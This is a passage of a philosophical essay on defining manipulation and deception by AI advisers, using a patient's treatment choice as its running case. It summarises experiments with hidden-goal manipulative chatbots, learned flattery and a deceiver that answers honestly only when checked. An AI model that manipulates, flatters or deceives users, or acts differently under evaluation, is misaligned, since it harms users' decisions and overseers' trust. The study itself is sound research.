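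A defender of the trickery account can answer the second example, because the politician presumably wants voters to believe that she will protect the environment. If she has no such plans, she is trying to give them a false belief. The cafeteria is a better counterexample, though people disagree about whether arranging food is manipulation. Case 5 supports Klenk more strongly than either example, because the system needn't be trying to give Ana any false belief, even about itself.

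### "Without regard" in a trained system

Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, applies the account to two situations that the trickery account misses. In the first, someone uses software that manipulates people without meaning it to. For example, a website owner may use a tool that tests different designs and automatically installs the one that sells most, and that design may manipulate customers in a way the owner never considered. In the second, the manipulation comes from the AI system's own behaviour. Klenk suggests that we can then ask about function instead of intention. For example, the function of a "watch next" suggestion is to keep people watching, not to reveal reasons to watch.

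He also sees a danger that all generative AI will count as manipulative. A model trained only to predict text doesn't have the function of revealing reasons either, but it would be unhelpful to call everything it writes manipulation. We therefore need to define more precisely what "without regard" means for a trained system.

It could mean that the training objective contains no term for soundness. In Case 5, the reward might be 1 when a listener agrees and 0 when she doesn't, so soundness would affect the reward only if it affected her agreement. With listeners like the equally qualified doctor in the earlier made-up example, sound arguments would get an average reward of 0.90 and unsound ones 0.40, so training would still favour sound arguments. With listeners like Ana, the averages are 0.90 and 0.88, so training would barely favour them. The same objective can therefore produce an adviser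 that is fairly careful with equals but careless with people who can't check its arguments.

Adding a term for soundness to the objective helps only if someone can measure soundness. If the people grading the arguments can't check them, the term rewards arguments that look sound. The objective is therefore good but not conclusive evidence of how a system chooses its arguments.

Testing what the trained system does would be more direct. Klenk suggests comparing its output with what it would have produced if its aim had been to reveal reasons. Researchers could use problems that experts have solved, choosing ones where an unsound argument is more convincing than the best sound one. If the system keeps giving the unsound argument, it is choosing without regard to soundness. This test doesn't require a theory of AI intentions, and Ana doesn't need to follow the arguments. But it assumes that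 the system behaves the same way on harder problems, where no expert knows the answer.

On the first condition, Cases 2 (hidden flaw), 6 (heightened fear) and 7 (misused trust) are manipulation too, because in each the AI uses something that influences Ana whether or not it reveals a reason. Case 3 (selected truths) is less clear, because the favourable trials reveal reasons for X, and the AI might have chosen something else if they hadn't. Klenk also says manipulators don't care whether their method helps someone assess her situation adequately, and by that broader standard Case 3 is manipulation.

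One of Klenk's examples resembles Case 4 (substitute argument). Kelly wants Bart to vote for Biden, and there is ample evidence in Biden's favour, but Bart's views about whom to trust prevent him from taking it in. So Kelly appeals to Bart's belief that people associated with donkeys deserve to win elections. Klenk isn't sure whether this is manipulation. His account seems to imply that it is, because the appeal to donkeys reveals no reason to vote for anyone.

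### Revealing a reason that Ana cannot grasp

In Case 1, the AI gives Ana a sound argument that she can't follow. The account's verdict depends on whether the argument reveals a reason to her.

On the natural reading of Klenk's definition, the argument doesn't reveal the reason to Ana, because she can't recognise what makes the argument good. Klenk requires people to act as they do because they recognise their reasons. The AI therefore violates the second condition. It may also violate the first, because an AI that knows its argument is beyond her can hardly be giving it in order to reveal the reason. On this reading, Case 1 is manipulation, and so is much honest advice from specialists.

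If presenting a sound argument is enough to reveal a reason, whether or not the listener can follow it, then Case 1 is not manipulation, but the requirement is too easy to meet. An adviser could send a patient a sound proof in a language she doesn't read and claim to have revealed his reasons. He could even choose the most obscure sound argument available because obscurity impresses people.

A better answer, in line with the earlier reply about deference, is that the AI reveals a different reason: that a reliable adviser recommends X. The warning directs Ana to this reason, and she can recognise it if she has evidence that the AI is reliable. Case 1 is then not manipulation.

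This clears the AI because of its warning, but does not explain why it gave Ana the argument. The AI might have had a good reason, such as letting another expert check the argument later. But if it included the argument because long technical explanations make patients agree, it chose carelessly what to tell her, even though the argument is sound. A recommendation with the warning and some evidence of the AI's track record would have revealed just as much to her.

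### Tarsney's semi-ideal conditions

Klenk's account still requires us to find out why a system produced a particular argument. Tarsney's definition avoids this because it depends only on how a statement affects people. He argues that an AI that can persuade voters to support an authoritarian is dangerous whatever is going on inside it.

Tarsney also thinks AI should meet stricter standards than we apply to people. We tolerate advertisers who mention only their product's strengths, partly because humans have roughly equal abilities, which limits how far one person can exploit another with selected truths. An AI that is much better at persuasion than people are might do serious harm without saying anything false. He therefore wants a definition that covers true but misleading statements.

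The remaining question is what to compare the effects with. We could ask whether a statement leads people to false or irrational beliefs, or to choices that are bad for them. Tarsney rejects this because someone would have to make controversial judgements about what is rational or good. It could also permit paternalism. For example, an AI might hide evidence about the side effects of vaccines so that people go on believing, correctly, that vaccines are generally safe. He compares people's beliefs and choices with their own standards instead, under what he calls semi-ideal conditions. A person is in these conditions with respect to a question or choice if

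- someone has presented her with all the available information that is relevant to it, and
- she has had enough time to deliberate, given how difficult it is.

"Available" means available to humanity as a whole, for instance on the public internet. The conditions are only semi-ideal because Tarsney doesn't assume that the person reasons well, draws the right conclusions from what she reads, has unlimited time or has information that isn't public. He wants researchers to be able to put real people in these conditions, at least approximately, and see what they think.

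A statement is then deceptive if it tends to move the person's beliefs further from those she would endorse under semi-ideal conditions, and manipulative if it tends to do the same to her choices. She would endorse a belief or choice if, when better informed, she would consider it appropriate for someone in her actual situation. This can differ from what she would do herself if better informed. For example, someone who knows little may be wise to find out more before acting, but her informed self would already have the information.

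For beliefs, we can measure the distance with probabilities. Suppose someone gives a claim a probability of 0.3 and would endorse 0.6 under semi-ideal conditions. A statement that lowers her probability to 0.2 is deceptive. So is one that raises it to 0.95, because that moves her from 0.3 away from 0.6 to 0.35 away. For choices, Tarsney suggests comparing what she chooses with what she would have chosen if the AI had said nothing. The statement is manipulative if it tends to make her choose something she would consider worse under semi-ideal conditions.

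This works well for Case 3. Under semi-ideal conditions, Ana would know about the contrary trials and would probably be less confident in X, even if she couldn't interpret them fully. The AI's selection is therefore deceptive. It is also manipulative if she would have chosen Y without it and would still prefer Y after seeing everything. In Case 5, we would compare the effect of the system's arguments with what listeners would endorse, so it doesn't matter that the system intends nothing.

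### Working through the hidden flaw

Case 2 is harder. Suppose Ana has every published trial and as much time as she likes. After long reflection, she still hasn't found the flaw and still thinks X is better. By Tarsney's definition, the AI has moved her towards the belief she would endorse, so its argument isn't deceptive. It isn't manipulative either, since she would endorse her choice of X.

An invented example shows how much depends on the benchmark. Ana puts the probability that X is the better treatment at 0.50 before she reads the argument and at 0.90 afterwards.

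| What Ana has under the benchmark | Probability she would endorse | Distance before the argument | Distance after it | Is the argument deceptive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the information and ample time | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.05 | No |
| The same, plus the ability to find the flaw | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.80 | Yes |

Leaving the AI's argument out of the information Ana has under the benchmark doesn't help. If she can't interpret the trials without that argument, she might still give X an even chance after years of reading. The flawed argument would then count as deceptive because it moved her from 0.50 to 0.90, but so would the sound argument in Case 1, unless something else gave her a reason to trust the AI.

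Adding the ability to find the flaw gives the right verdict on Case 2, but somebody then has to decide which abilities the improved Ana has and which of her conclusions count as finding a flaw. This may be easy for a sign error in a proof, but medical experts disagree about how far a result in younger patients applies to older ones, or whether a small trial should outweigh a large but less careful one. Settling such questions for Ana requires the controversial judgements about rationality that Tarsney wanted to avoid. The benchmark would also no longer describe conditions that anyone could put the real Ana in.

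A defender could say that enough time for a question this difficult includes the years Ana would need to train as a specialist. But even that training might not be enough, because no doctor she can reach can evaluate the analysis either.

### An expert's report of the flaw

A better reply for Tarsney is that Ana doesn't have to find the flaw herself if the relevant information includes a report by someone who has found it. She could read that the argument fails at a certain step, lower her probability for X to, say, 0.20, and come to regard her choice as a mistake. The argument would then count as both deceptive and manipulative, and Tarsney wouldn't have to assume that Ana reasons better than she does.

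This reply works when such a report exists and Ana would believe it. If nobody has found the flaw, there is no report to give her, just as there was none for readers of OpenAI's withdrawn manuscripts until someone noticed the sign error. The reply also implies that an argument can become deceptive because an expert publishes a criticism, even though the AI's conduct hasn't changed. Counting reports that experts could write but haven't would avoid this, but we would then have to specify how able the experts are and how long they have, which brings back the problem of adding abilities.

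Ana must also decide whether to believe the report. If a second expert defends the argument, or the AI answers the criticism fluently, she can't tell who is right even with all the information, which is the problem Goldman's novice faces. The verdict on the AI then depends on which expert she happens to trust.

Tarsney proposes "defensive systems", AI models that check other models' statements and add missing context, which could make helpful reports more common. He thinks such systems could work even against more capable models, because it is usually easier to lead people towards what they would believe on reflection than away from it. The defender can present the relevant information and let people think, while a deceiver has to keep a set of falsehoods consistent. But this advantage is weaker in Case 2, where more information and time don't lead Ana to the truth. There, the defensive system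 has to find the flaw, and Ana needs a reason to trust its report.

Learning that the AI itself registers the argument as unsound would settle the matter for her more easily than a technical criticism, because she could understand it without following the argument. But this information isn't publicly available, and finding it out means looking for something like a belief inside the AI, which Tarsney's definition was meant to make unnecessary.

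He also proposes that AI-generated content include a record of the model, the prompt and the full original output. The prompt would show whether a user had told the AI to persuade Ana at any cost. In Case 5, however, the pressure to win agreement came from training, and the prompt might be just a request for advice.

### Mistakes, habits and strategies

Judging statements only by their effects also makes it hard to distinguish deception from honest error. In his 2026 draft *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, Thormann criticises what he calls behavioural definitions, which don't mention belief-like or desire-like states in the deceiver. His examples are Tarsney's definition and the one in Dung's *A Two-Step, Multidimensional Account of Deception in Language Models* (2025). On Dung's definition, the capacity for deception requires at least being able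 to produce false beliefs in others to achieve one's own goals. As Thormann explains, Dung treats a system's goals only as a useful way to explain and predict what it does.

Thormann imagines that Mary's phone shows the wrong date. She tells John that it is Tuesday and convinces him by showing him the phone. Mary has made a mistake, but her statement moves John away from what he would believe if he had all the information, so it is deceptive by Tarsney's definition. The definition also covers a language model that has picked up from internet forums the false claim that a seahorse emoji exists, and sincerely repeats it to a user with a link to one of the forums. Thormann thinks that neither case is strategic deception.

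He makes a similar point about learned habits. An opossum plays dead without trying to make a predator believe anything, and a language model may flatter users only because contradicting them led to bad ratings. Case 5 is similar.

Thormann's own definition uses "g-beliefs" and "g-desires", simplified versions of beliefs and desires that even a thermostat can have. They are internal states that together produce behaviour that would tend to bring about what the system g-desires if what it g-believes were true. They must also combine flexibly, so that changing a g-belief or g-desire can change the behaviour. A system strategically deceives someone if it causes her to believe something false, g-believes the opposite, and acts as it does because it g-desires her to have that belief and g-believes that its behaviour will produce it.

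This definition excludes Mary's mistake and the learned flattery. It also classifies Case 5 the same way the trickery account does. Case 7 is more likely to be strategic deception, because the AI registers its claim as false, but we would still need to know whether the AI g-desires Ana to believe the claim.

Thormann acknowledges that Tarsney wasn't trying to define strategic deception, so Thormann's examples don't refute Tarsney's definition. They do show that the definition can't replace an account of what the AI is doing. A bad argument does Ana the same damage whether it comes from a mistake, a habit or a plan, but the source matters to someone trying to prevent the next one. A habit of flattery will probably still appear when researchers test the system, while a system that deceives strategically can give honest answers whenever it detects that someone is checking.

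## Manipulation as exploiting a vulnerability

In Case 6 (heightened fear), the AI would probably have had less success with a patient whose mother had come through her operation safely. On the vulnerability account, this difference matters most because it reflects how the AI influenced Ana: it found a weak point in how she decides and exploited it. That is manipulation even if everything the AI told her was true.

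### Deception or a supposed weakness

Rudinow's 1978 paper, the source of the story about Smith and the psychiatric clinic, contains an early version of the account. He first proposed that manipulators influence people "by means of deception or pressure or by playing on a supposed weakness" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). He then dropped pressure because the only kind he counted as manipulative was already covered by playing on a weakness. On his final definition, someone attempts to manipulate a person if he tries to influence her by deceiving her or by playing on one of her supposed weaknesses.

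Rudinow's definition requires only a "supposed" weakness, so the weakness need not be real. If Irving wrongly thinks Tonya can't bear to seem selfish, and calls her selfish to get his way, he has tried to manipulate her even if she laughs it off. The definition therefore depends partly on what the manipulator believes, as the trickery account does.

The weakness is sometimes hard to identify. Smith got his bed by making it practically impossible for the admitting officer to send him away, but the officer's sense of duty towards a man who had just come down from a water tower is hardly a weakness. Noggle read Rudinow as describing people who manoeuvre others into situations with very limited options, which fits the officer's case better.

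The encyclopedia also objects to definitions that join two kinds of influence with an "or", because they don't explain why both kinds are manipulation. With such a definition, Rudinow can count Cases 2 (hidden flaw) and 7 (misused trust) as manipulation because the AI deceives Ana, without mentioning any weakness. We have to set aside the deception half of his definition to see whether exploitation explains anything about the gap.

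### Hidden influence and exploited weaknesses

Writing about digital technology in 2019, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum say that manipulators find and exploit vulnerabilities in how people make decisions, and hide their influence so that people aren't conscious of it and couldn't easily become aware of it. An online shop would do both if it learned from a customer's browsing that he buys on impulse late at night, and saved its offers until then.

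Influence can be hidden without exploiting a vulnerability, and the reverse is also possible. An adviser who takes a rival product's brochure off the rack before his client arrives hides his influence from her, but he doesn't use any weakness in how she decides. "Social proof", the use of people's tendency to follow the crowd, can exploit a weakness without being hidden. Noggle sees nothing deceptive in exploiting this tendency, but he thinks Jim Jones clearly manipulated the members of his People's Temple by doing so.

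### What the account explains about Ana's fear

Exploitation explains Case 6 better than hiding does, because Ana could still be afraid even after the AI admitted everything. Google DeepMind (2026) introduces harmful manipulation with a similar example, in which an AI uses fear to pressure someone into an ill-informed health decision.

The account also suggests a way to test the case from outside. Researchers could give the same system Ana's records with her mother's death removed and see whether it still keeps returning to the anaesthetic. If it mentions the anaesthetic only once, the extra emphasis in Ana's case came from the information about her mother's death. The trickery account has no test this simple for Case 6.

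However, a good doctor would also treat the two patients differently. He might spend longer on the anaesthetic with Ana to reassure her. He might also have a medical reason to raise it, since some dangerous reactions to anaesthetics run in families. A difference between the two conversations shows that the AI used the information about her mother, but not that it exploited her. To show exploitation, we also need to know whether the AI pushed her fear above what the risk warrants, so the account needs a standard for emotions after all. It can at least take that standard from medicine rather than from the AI's own view.

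### A trait, a shared bias or a weak position

"Vulnerability" can mean at least three things, and Ana is vulnerable in all of them.

Vulnerability can mean a trait or condition that some people have and others don't, such as old age, illness or recent grief. This is the most familiar meaning, and legislators often use it, as in the European Union's AI Act. Ana is seriously ill, and her mother's death has left her with a fear that most patients don't have.

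A vulnerability can also be a bias that most people share. The doctor who reworded the survival figure for Ms Jackson didn't need to know anything special about her, because nearly everyone is open to this kind of influence, including people who are healthy, well educated and on their guard.

Finally, vulnerability can mean a weak position relative to someone else. Natali Helberger and her co-authors develop this meaning for consumer law in *Choice Architectures in the Digital Economy* (2022). European law had mostly treated vulnerable consumers as a special group, distinct from the average consumer. Helberger and her co-authors argue that almost everyone is vulnerable in digital markets, because the seller designs the setting in which people choose, collects data about them and can keep adjusting what each person sees. They call this "digital vulnerability". It depends on the relationship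 between buyer and seller, so the same person can be vulnerable to a large platform but not to a corner shop.

The gap also puts Ana in a weak position, though for a different reason. An AI that had no personal data about her and no control over what else she read could still reason in ways she can't check. Becoming calmer or less biased wouldn't help her much, since even a level-headed specialist couldn't evaluate the analysis.

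### An experiment with hidden goals and psychological tactics

If AI manipulation works by exploiting people's weaknesses, then an AI that knows the standard psychological tactics might be expected to manipulate people more effectively than one that doesn't. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, tested this in a randomised experiment with 233 participants, who each worked through three invented scenarios. Some participants saw only scenarios about purchases, such as choosing a fitness tracker, and others saw only scenarios about emotional problems, such as a quarrel with a friend. Every scenario had one good option and three harmful ones. One harmful product, for example, cost little at first but required a subscription that took it over the budget.

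Participants rated the four options, talked to an AI for at least ten turns and then rated the options again. All the agents ran on GPT-4o, which is now long out of date. A neutral agent had instructions to help. A second agent had a hidden goal, set by a system that gave it 100 points for steering the participant to one particular harmful option, 50 for another and none for the good one. A third agent had the same goal and a list of manipulation tactics, including charm, guilt trips and false urgency.

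| | Neutral agent | Hidden goal only | Hidden goal and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odds ratio, purchases | 1 (baseline) | 5.24 | 7.96 |
| Odds ratio, emotional problems | 1 (baseline) | 5.52 | 5.71 |
| Participants who mentioned signs of a hidden motive, purchases | 0% | 13.2% | 28.9% |
| Participants who mentioned signs of a hidden motive, emotional problems | 2.5% | 8.1% | 9.7% |

The odds ratios come from the latest version of the paper and compare the odds that participants rated the agent's target above the good option. If this happened in 20 per cent of cases with the neutral agent, for instance, a ratio of 5.24 would mean that it happened in about 57 per cent with the other agent, which is less than three times as likely, not 5.24 times. The paper's first version also gives the share of decisions that moved towards a harmful option. With emotional problems, this was about 42 per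 cent for both manipulative agents and 13 per cent for the neutral one. With purchases, it was about 60 per cent for both manipulative agents, but the abstract and the results section give different figures for the neutral agent (36 and 28 per cent).

Sabour and colleagues found no clear evidence that the list of tactics made the agent more effective overall. However, each of the six groups had only about 39 people, so the experiment could have missed a moderate difference.

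The agent with only a hidden goal may still have exploited participants' weaknesses. Sabour and colleagues gave every agent the participant's personality traits and told both manipulative agents to consider the vulnerabilities that go with those traits before replying. The experiment therefore suggests that a model doesn't need a list of tactics to steer people, but it doesn't show how well the model would have done without looking for weaknesses.

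A much larger study, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to that comparison. It included 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. One version of the AI had a covert goal and explicit instructions to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt. Another had the same covert goal but was instructed not to deceive anyone. A comparison group read information cards that also favoured one side.

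In conversations about public policy, the AI with explicit instructions used a manipulative tactic in 30.3 per cent of its replies, compared with 8.8 per cent for the other version. Appeals to fear were among the most common tactics. Yet the two versions did not differ significantly in how much they changed people's beliefs or behaviour. But in the health experiment, where people chose between a more effective food supplement and one with fewer side effects, the AI with explicit instructions made people switch sides more often than either the other version or the cards did. Health is the subject closest to Ana's choice, although nobody in the experiment faced anything like her illness.

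Sabour and colleagues excluded people who reported a physical or mental illness, and the manipulative agents still had large effects. An AI can evidently mislead people who have no unusual weakness, although lower self-esteem did predict worse decisions about purchases. The experiment provides less evidence about weak positions, because the scenarios required little expertise and participants could compare the options themselves. The choices were also hypothetical, and people may be more careful with their own money.

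### Whether the gap is a vulnerability

Suppose that Ana's inability to evaluate the AI's argument is a vulnerability. She can't get rid of it, the AI can take advantage of it, and it affects what she accepts. But she is equally vulnerable in Case 1, where the argument is sound, and in Case 2. The AI warns her about her weak position in Case 1, but she still can't evaluate the argument. If relying on this vulnerability is enough for manipulation, then the honest AI also manipulates Ana, and almost every specialist who advises a layperson manipulates that person.

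Now suppose being unable to follow an expert isn't a vulnerability, perhaps because it is a normal part of life and not a defect in how someone decides. Then Case 1 is fine. But Case 2 seems fine too, because the AI uses neutral language and doesn't play on any fear, so it exploits no vulnerability.

A defender could look for some other weakness in Case 2. Perhaps Ana, like most people, is impressed by long technical arguments whether or not they are any good. But the argument in Case 1 can be just as long and technical. Although the warning might make her a little less impressed by it, it would be strange if that were the whole difference between honest advice and manipulation.

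A better reply is that exploiting a weakness is more than benefiting from it. In the encyclopedia's example from the debate about nudges, a man on his way to a job interview can't avoid bumping into people on a crowded subway train, but that doesn't entitle him to shove a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes. Similarly, the AI can't help being better at this kind of reasoning than Ana is, but that doesn't entitle it to use this advantage in every way it can. We still need to say which uses count as exploitation.

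### Use against the person's interests

One answer is that the AI exploits Ana's weakness when it uses that weakness against her interests. The AI's advice benefits her in Case 1, where X is the better treatment, but leaves her with the worse treatment in Case 2. On this view, the AI exploits her weakness only in Case 2, which is the right verdict on both cases.

The problem is that the account's verdicts depend on how things turn out. Case 4 (substitute argument) no longer counts as manipulation, because X is the better treatment there and the invalid argument did Ana good. People disagree about Case 4, so that alone is not a decisive objection. But the descriptions of Cases 3 (selected truths) and 6 don't specify which treatment is better. If it is X, the account implies that the AI could suppress the contrary trials, or terrify Ana about the anaesthetic, without manipulating her. This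 would make the account unreliable even in Case 6, which it was supposed to explain best. The account also conflicts with the earlier example in which Irving manipulates a woman for her own good when she is tempted to return to an abusive partner.

The account could borrow Barnhill's condition that the influence be of a kind that is typically against the person's interests. Frightening people out of proportion to the risk usually harms them, so Case 6 again counts as manipulation, whichever treatment is better. But whether an influence is typically harmful depends on how we describe it. "Giving someone an invalid argument" is typically harmful, but "giving someone an argument that she can't check" is typically harmful only if most advisers who do it are unreliable or dishonest. If we use the second description, the honest AI in Case 1 could become a manipulator because other companies released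 bad systems. To avoid this, we have to use the first, and then the verdict depends on the argument's invalidity rather than on Ana's weakness.

Ana also seems to have an interest in making her own decision well, apart from her interest in getting the right treatment. If so, cases 3, 4 and 6 all set back her interests. But we then need to know what counts as deciding well when a person can't assess the argument for the decision, which is the question the other accounts were meant to answer.

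### When the AI admits that she cannot check

The other obvious answer is that exploitation has to be covert. The AI in Case 1 tells Ana that she can't check its argument, so she knows she is in a weak position and can decide what to do about it. If the AI in Case 2 doesn't tell her this, it exploits a weakness she may not have noticed.

But we can add the warning to Case 2. The AI gives Ana the unsound argument and says, "You can't check this, so you would be relying on me." The warning is true. Ana knows that she is in a weak position and that the AI knows it, and she accepts the argument anyway. If the hidden element was supposed to be the AI's use of her weak position, the account wrongly implies that the AI no longer manipulates her, because that use is no longer hidden. The warning may make things worse, because people tend to trust an adviser who admits the limits of what he can show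 them.

Openness is also a poor defence against manipulation in ordinary politics. Noggle describes Andrew Sabl's argument that politicians who bend voting procedures to their advantage don't need secrecy. They can release huge amounts of information about the procedures along with a biased summary. Most people are too bewildered to see what is going on, and becoming an expert often isn't worth the effort.

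A general disclosure can do little to reduce a chatbot's influence, as an experiment on investment advice shows. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) asked people to choose between two imaginary index funds, one of which was strictly better. According to an announcement by the University of Bayreuth (2026), the better offer wasn't immediately obvious, and participants earned more if they chose well. A chatbot that recommended the better fund raised the share of good choices by over 20 percentage points, and one that recommended the worse fund lowered it by almost 30. The advice was just as influential when participants believed the chatbot came from a bank with an interest in the outcome, even though the experimenters had disclosed that interest to them.

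More specific disclosures seem to work much better. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, had 488 people seek advice from an AI with a harmful hidden goal. Some of them used an interface that pointed out manipulative tactics during the conversation, explained how each worked and named the hidden aim it might serve. These users' beliefs moved 78 per cent less towards the AI's goal than those of people without the interface. They also trusted the AI's reliability and intentions less. Since every participant talked to a manipulative AI, we can't tell whether the interface helped people recognise bad advice or made them distrust all advice.

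The two experiments differ too much to compare directly, but they suggest that knowing about a possible conflict of interest is much less useful than knowing what is wrong with a particular message. In Case 2, telling Ana that she can't check the argument is no substitute for telling her that it is unsound.

### Could the flaw be what is hidden?

A defender of Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum could therefore say that the AI in Case 2 hides the flaw. Even with the warning, Ana doesn't know that the argument is unsound and couldn't easily find out, though she may know that she can't evaluate it.

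This suggests that an adviser exploits Ana's inability to evaluate an argument when she would reject the argument if she could evaluate it. She would still accept the argument in Case 1, because it is sound, but in Case 2 she would see the flaw, so only there does the influence depend on her inability. We can therefore call her inability a vulnerability without saying that every adviser who speaks to her exploits it, which resolves the dilemma about the gap.

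The same test works for Case 7, where Ana would reject the false claim if she could check it. For Case 3, we also have to imagine that she could see what the AI left out. In Case 4, the result depends on whether we test her acceptance of the argument or her choice. If Ana could evaluate everything, she would reject the simple argument but still choose X, because she could now follow the real argument. The AI exploited the fact that she couldn't evaluate the simple argument to get her to accept it, but not to get her to make a choice she would otherwise reject.

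This is the best version of the vulnerability account, but it counts some honest mistakes as manipulation. Suppose the AI registers its argument as sound and is wrong. Ana would reject the argument if she could evaluate it, so the influence depends on her weakness, as it does in Case 2. Yet an adviser who sincerely passes on a bad argument is not exploiting anyone. To exclude him, the account must require that the influencer know about the flaw or, for an AI, register it. The trickery account already decides cases by this test. The requirement also means that Case 5 (trained for agreement) is not manipulation, since nothing in that system registers a flaw.

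The doctor who knowingly gives an equally qualified colleague an invalid argument raises a further problem. The colleague may be alert and able to find the mistake, but happen to miss it. This is manipulation if Case 2 is, yet there is no gap in qualifications and no obvious bias to exploit. If being able to make a mistake counts as a vulnerability, then everyone is vulnerable to every bad argument they might fail to see through, and calling the influence exploitation adds nothing to calling it a trick.

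In Case 6, by contrast, we still need the weakness to explain what the AI did. There may be no bad argument for Ana to find, and she might stay afraid even if she could evaluate the AI's reasoning, since people can know a risk is small and still be terrified of it. Rudinow's two-part definition fits this result fairly well, since the deception part covers Case 2 and the weakness part covers Case 6, but it doesn't explain why both should count as manipulation.

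## Combined definitions in AI research and law

Rudinow defined manipulation as involving either deception or the exploitation of weakness, and left open what the two have in common. People who test AI systems or write laws about them often deliberately combine accounts in a similar way, because they can't wait for philosophers to agree on one. Their definitions cover more tactics than any single account does, but can also include the mistakes of the accounts they combine.

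### Bypassing, faulty mental states or pressure

Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021), in *Alignment of Language Agents*, define manipulation for AI systems that act only by producing text. On their definition, such a system manipulates someone if she responds to its message in a way that benefits the system, and she does so because

- the message bypassed her rational deliberation,
- she adopted a faulty mental state, or
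- the system put her under pressure by making her pay a cost for not doing what it said.

The list doesn't include vulnerabilities, so Case 6 (heightened fear) counts because Ana ends up with an excessive fear, not because the AI used her mother's death to produce it.

Kenton and colleagues ask whether the person's response helped to increase the system's objective, the quantity its developers trained it to maximise. They want to pick out manipulation that training encourages and leave out accidents. The system doesn't have to intend the manipulation.

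They admit that the definition may be too broad, since it covers stories that play on the reader's emotions and jokes that work by briefly making the listener believe something false. They accept this because, for safety purposes, they would rather know about all such behaviour, including harmless cases. That seems reasonable for a warning system if somebody investigates each warning, but less so if every positive result automatically leads to a penalty.

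Suppose Ana's AI was rewarded in training whenever a patient accepted its recommendation. Case 2 (hidden flaw) is then manipulation, because she falsely believes that the argument supports X and her choice benefits the AI. In Case 1 (sound argument) she has no faulty belief and is under no pressure, so whether the AI manipulates her depends on whether taking its word bypasses her deliberation. If it does, honest advice counts as manipulation. The definition also counts an AI as manipulative when it sincerely passes on a bad argument, because training that rewards agreement also rewards persuasive mistakes.

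The benefit condition can also exclude too much. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, point out that a language model can learn manipulative behaviour by imitating text from the internet. If its training rewarded only accurate imitation, the model does not benefit from Ana's choice under that objective, however badly it misleads her.

### Incentives, intent, covertness and harm

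Carroll and colleagues describe four dimensions that a definition of manipulation might use, but don't settle on a definition. They explain why each dimension is hard both to include and to leave out.

A system has an *incentive* to influence people if doing so would increase its reward during training. One way to look for incentives is to draw a diagram of what affects what. In Ana's case, arrows would run from the AI's message to her belief, from her belief to her choice, and from her choice to the reward. The AI can increase its reward by changing her belief, so it has an incentive to change it. The diagram is the same for Cases 1 and 2 because the reward depends on whether she agrees, not on whether the argument is sound. If the reward depended on her recovery instead, the AI would still have an incentive to influence her, but towards the better treatment.

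A system may have an incentive to manipulate people but not do so, because it never learned how. It can also manipulate people without an incentive, since even an untrained system could produce a manipulative message by chance.

Carroll and colleagues say a system has *intent* if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. There is no agreed way to measure this. But a definition that leaves out intent may include behaviour that a system tried only once while exploring, just because the behaviour was harmful, hidden and would have earned a reward.

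*Covertness* is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the AI is trying to change her. Carroll and colleagues think that manipulation probably requires it. They call the influence persuasion if she knows about it and agrees to it, and coercion if she knows about it but doesn't agree. This fits Case 6 badly, because if Ana notices what the AI is doing and objects, the case becomes coercion even though the AI hasn't taken any option away from her.

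They also suggest that many AI systems may already be covert because people don't understand how they work. Taken literally, this makes even Case 1 covert, because the warning tells Ana that she is relying on the AI but not how the AI reached its conclusion.

*Harm* requires a comparison with what would otherwise have happened. Comparing a person with how she was before the conversation doesn't work, because people also change for the better, for example by reading the news. It is more sensible to compare her with how she would have changed without the AI, but somebody then has to decide what "without the AI" means. Ana might have consulted a different system, relied on a doctor's best guess or tossed a coin. Some researchers avoid the question by treating all intentional influence as manipulation, but Carroll and colleagues reply that this would include software that chooses maths exercises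 to teach people maths.

### Harm from the process and harm from the outcome

A definition of manipulation can involve harm without requiring a harmful outcome. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes outcome harm, which results from what someone was persuaded to believe or do, from process harm, which comes from the way the AI persuaded her. Rational persuasion can cause outcome harm, for instance if an AI gives someone good reasons to eat more healthily and she goes on to develop an eating disorder. The paper argues that manipulation always causes process harm, because it damages a person's autonomy or her ability to think well, even if it causes no outcome harm.

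This helps with Case 3 (selected truths). If X is better, Ana may suffer no outcome harm, but hiding the contrary trials could still have damaged her ability to decide. El-Sayed and colleagues list cherry-picking among the mechanisms of persuasion they want to study.

Their definition covers AI outputs that are likely to persuade people by exploiting biases and mental shortcuts or by misrepresenting information, in ways likely to degrade their decision-making. The condition about degraded decision-making is important because mental shortcuts are often useful. For example, trusting a reliable specialist is a shortcut that usually improves a patient's decision.

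In a footnote in the same work, El-Sayed and colleagues write that using technical terms the audience can't understand is not rational persuasion, and moves towards manipulation disguised as rational persuasion. Read strictly, this means the AI's argument in Case 1 isn't rational persuasion, even though it is sound, because it is beyond Ana and anyone she can consult. The footnote is more plausible as a rule against presenting an argument the listener can't understand as one they can assess. The AI in Case 1 doesn't do this, because it tells Ana that she can't check the argument.

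### The European Union's ban

The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, bans certain kinds of manipulation by AI. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5* reproduces the wording of Article 5(1)(a), which prohibits selling or using an AI system if

- it uses subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques,
- the objective or the effect is to materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision,
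- this leads them to take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken, and
- the decision causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

Article 5(1)(b) prohibits systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It too applies only if the objective or effect is to materially distort behaviour in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

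On 4 February 2025, the European Commission published guidelines on these bans. According to Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, the guidelines divide each ban into conditions that must all be met. Any one of the listed techniques is therefore enough to meet the condition on techniques, but the ban applies only if the other conditions are also met.

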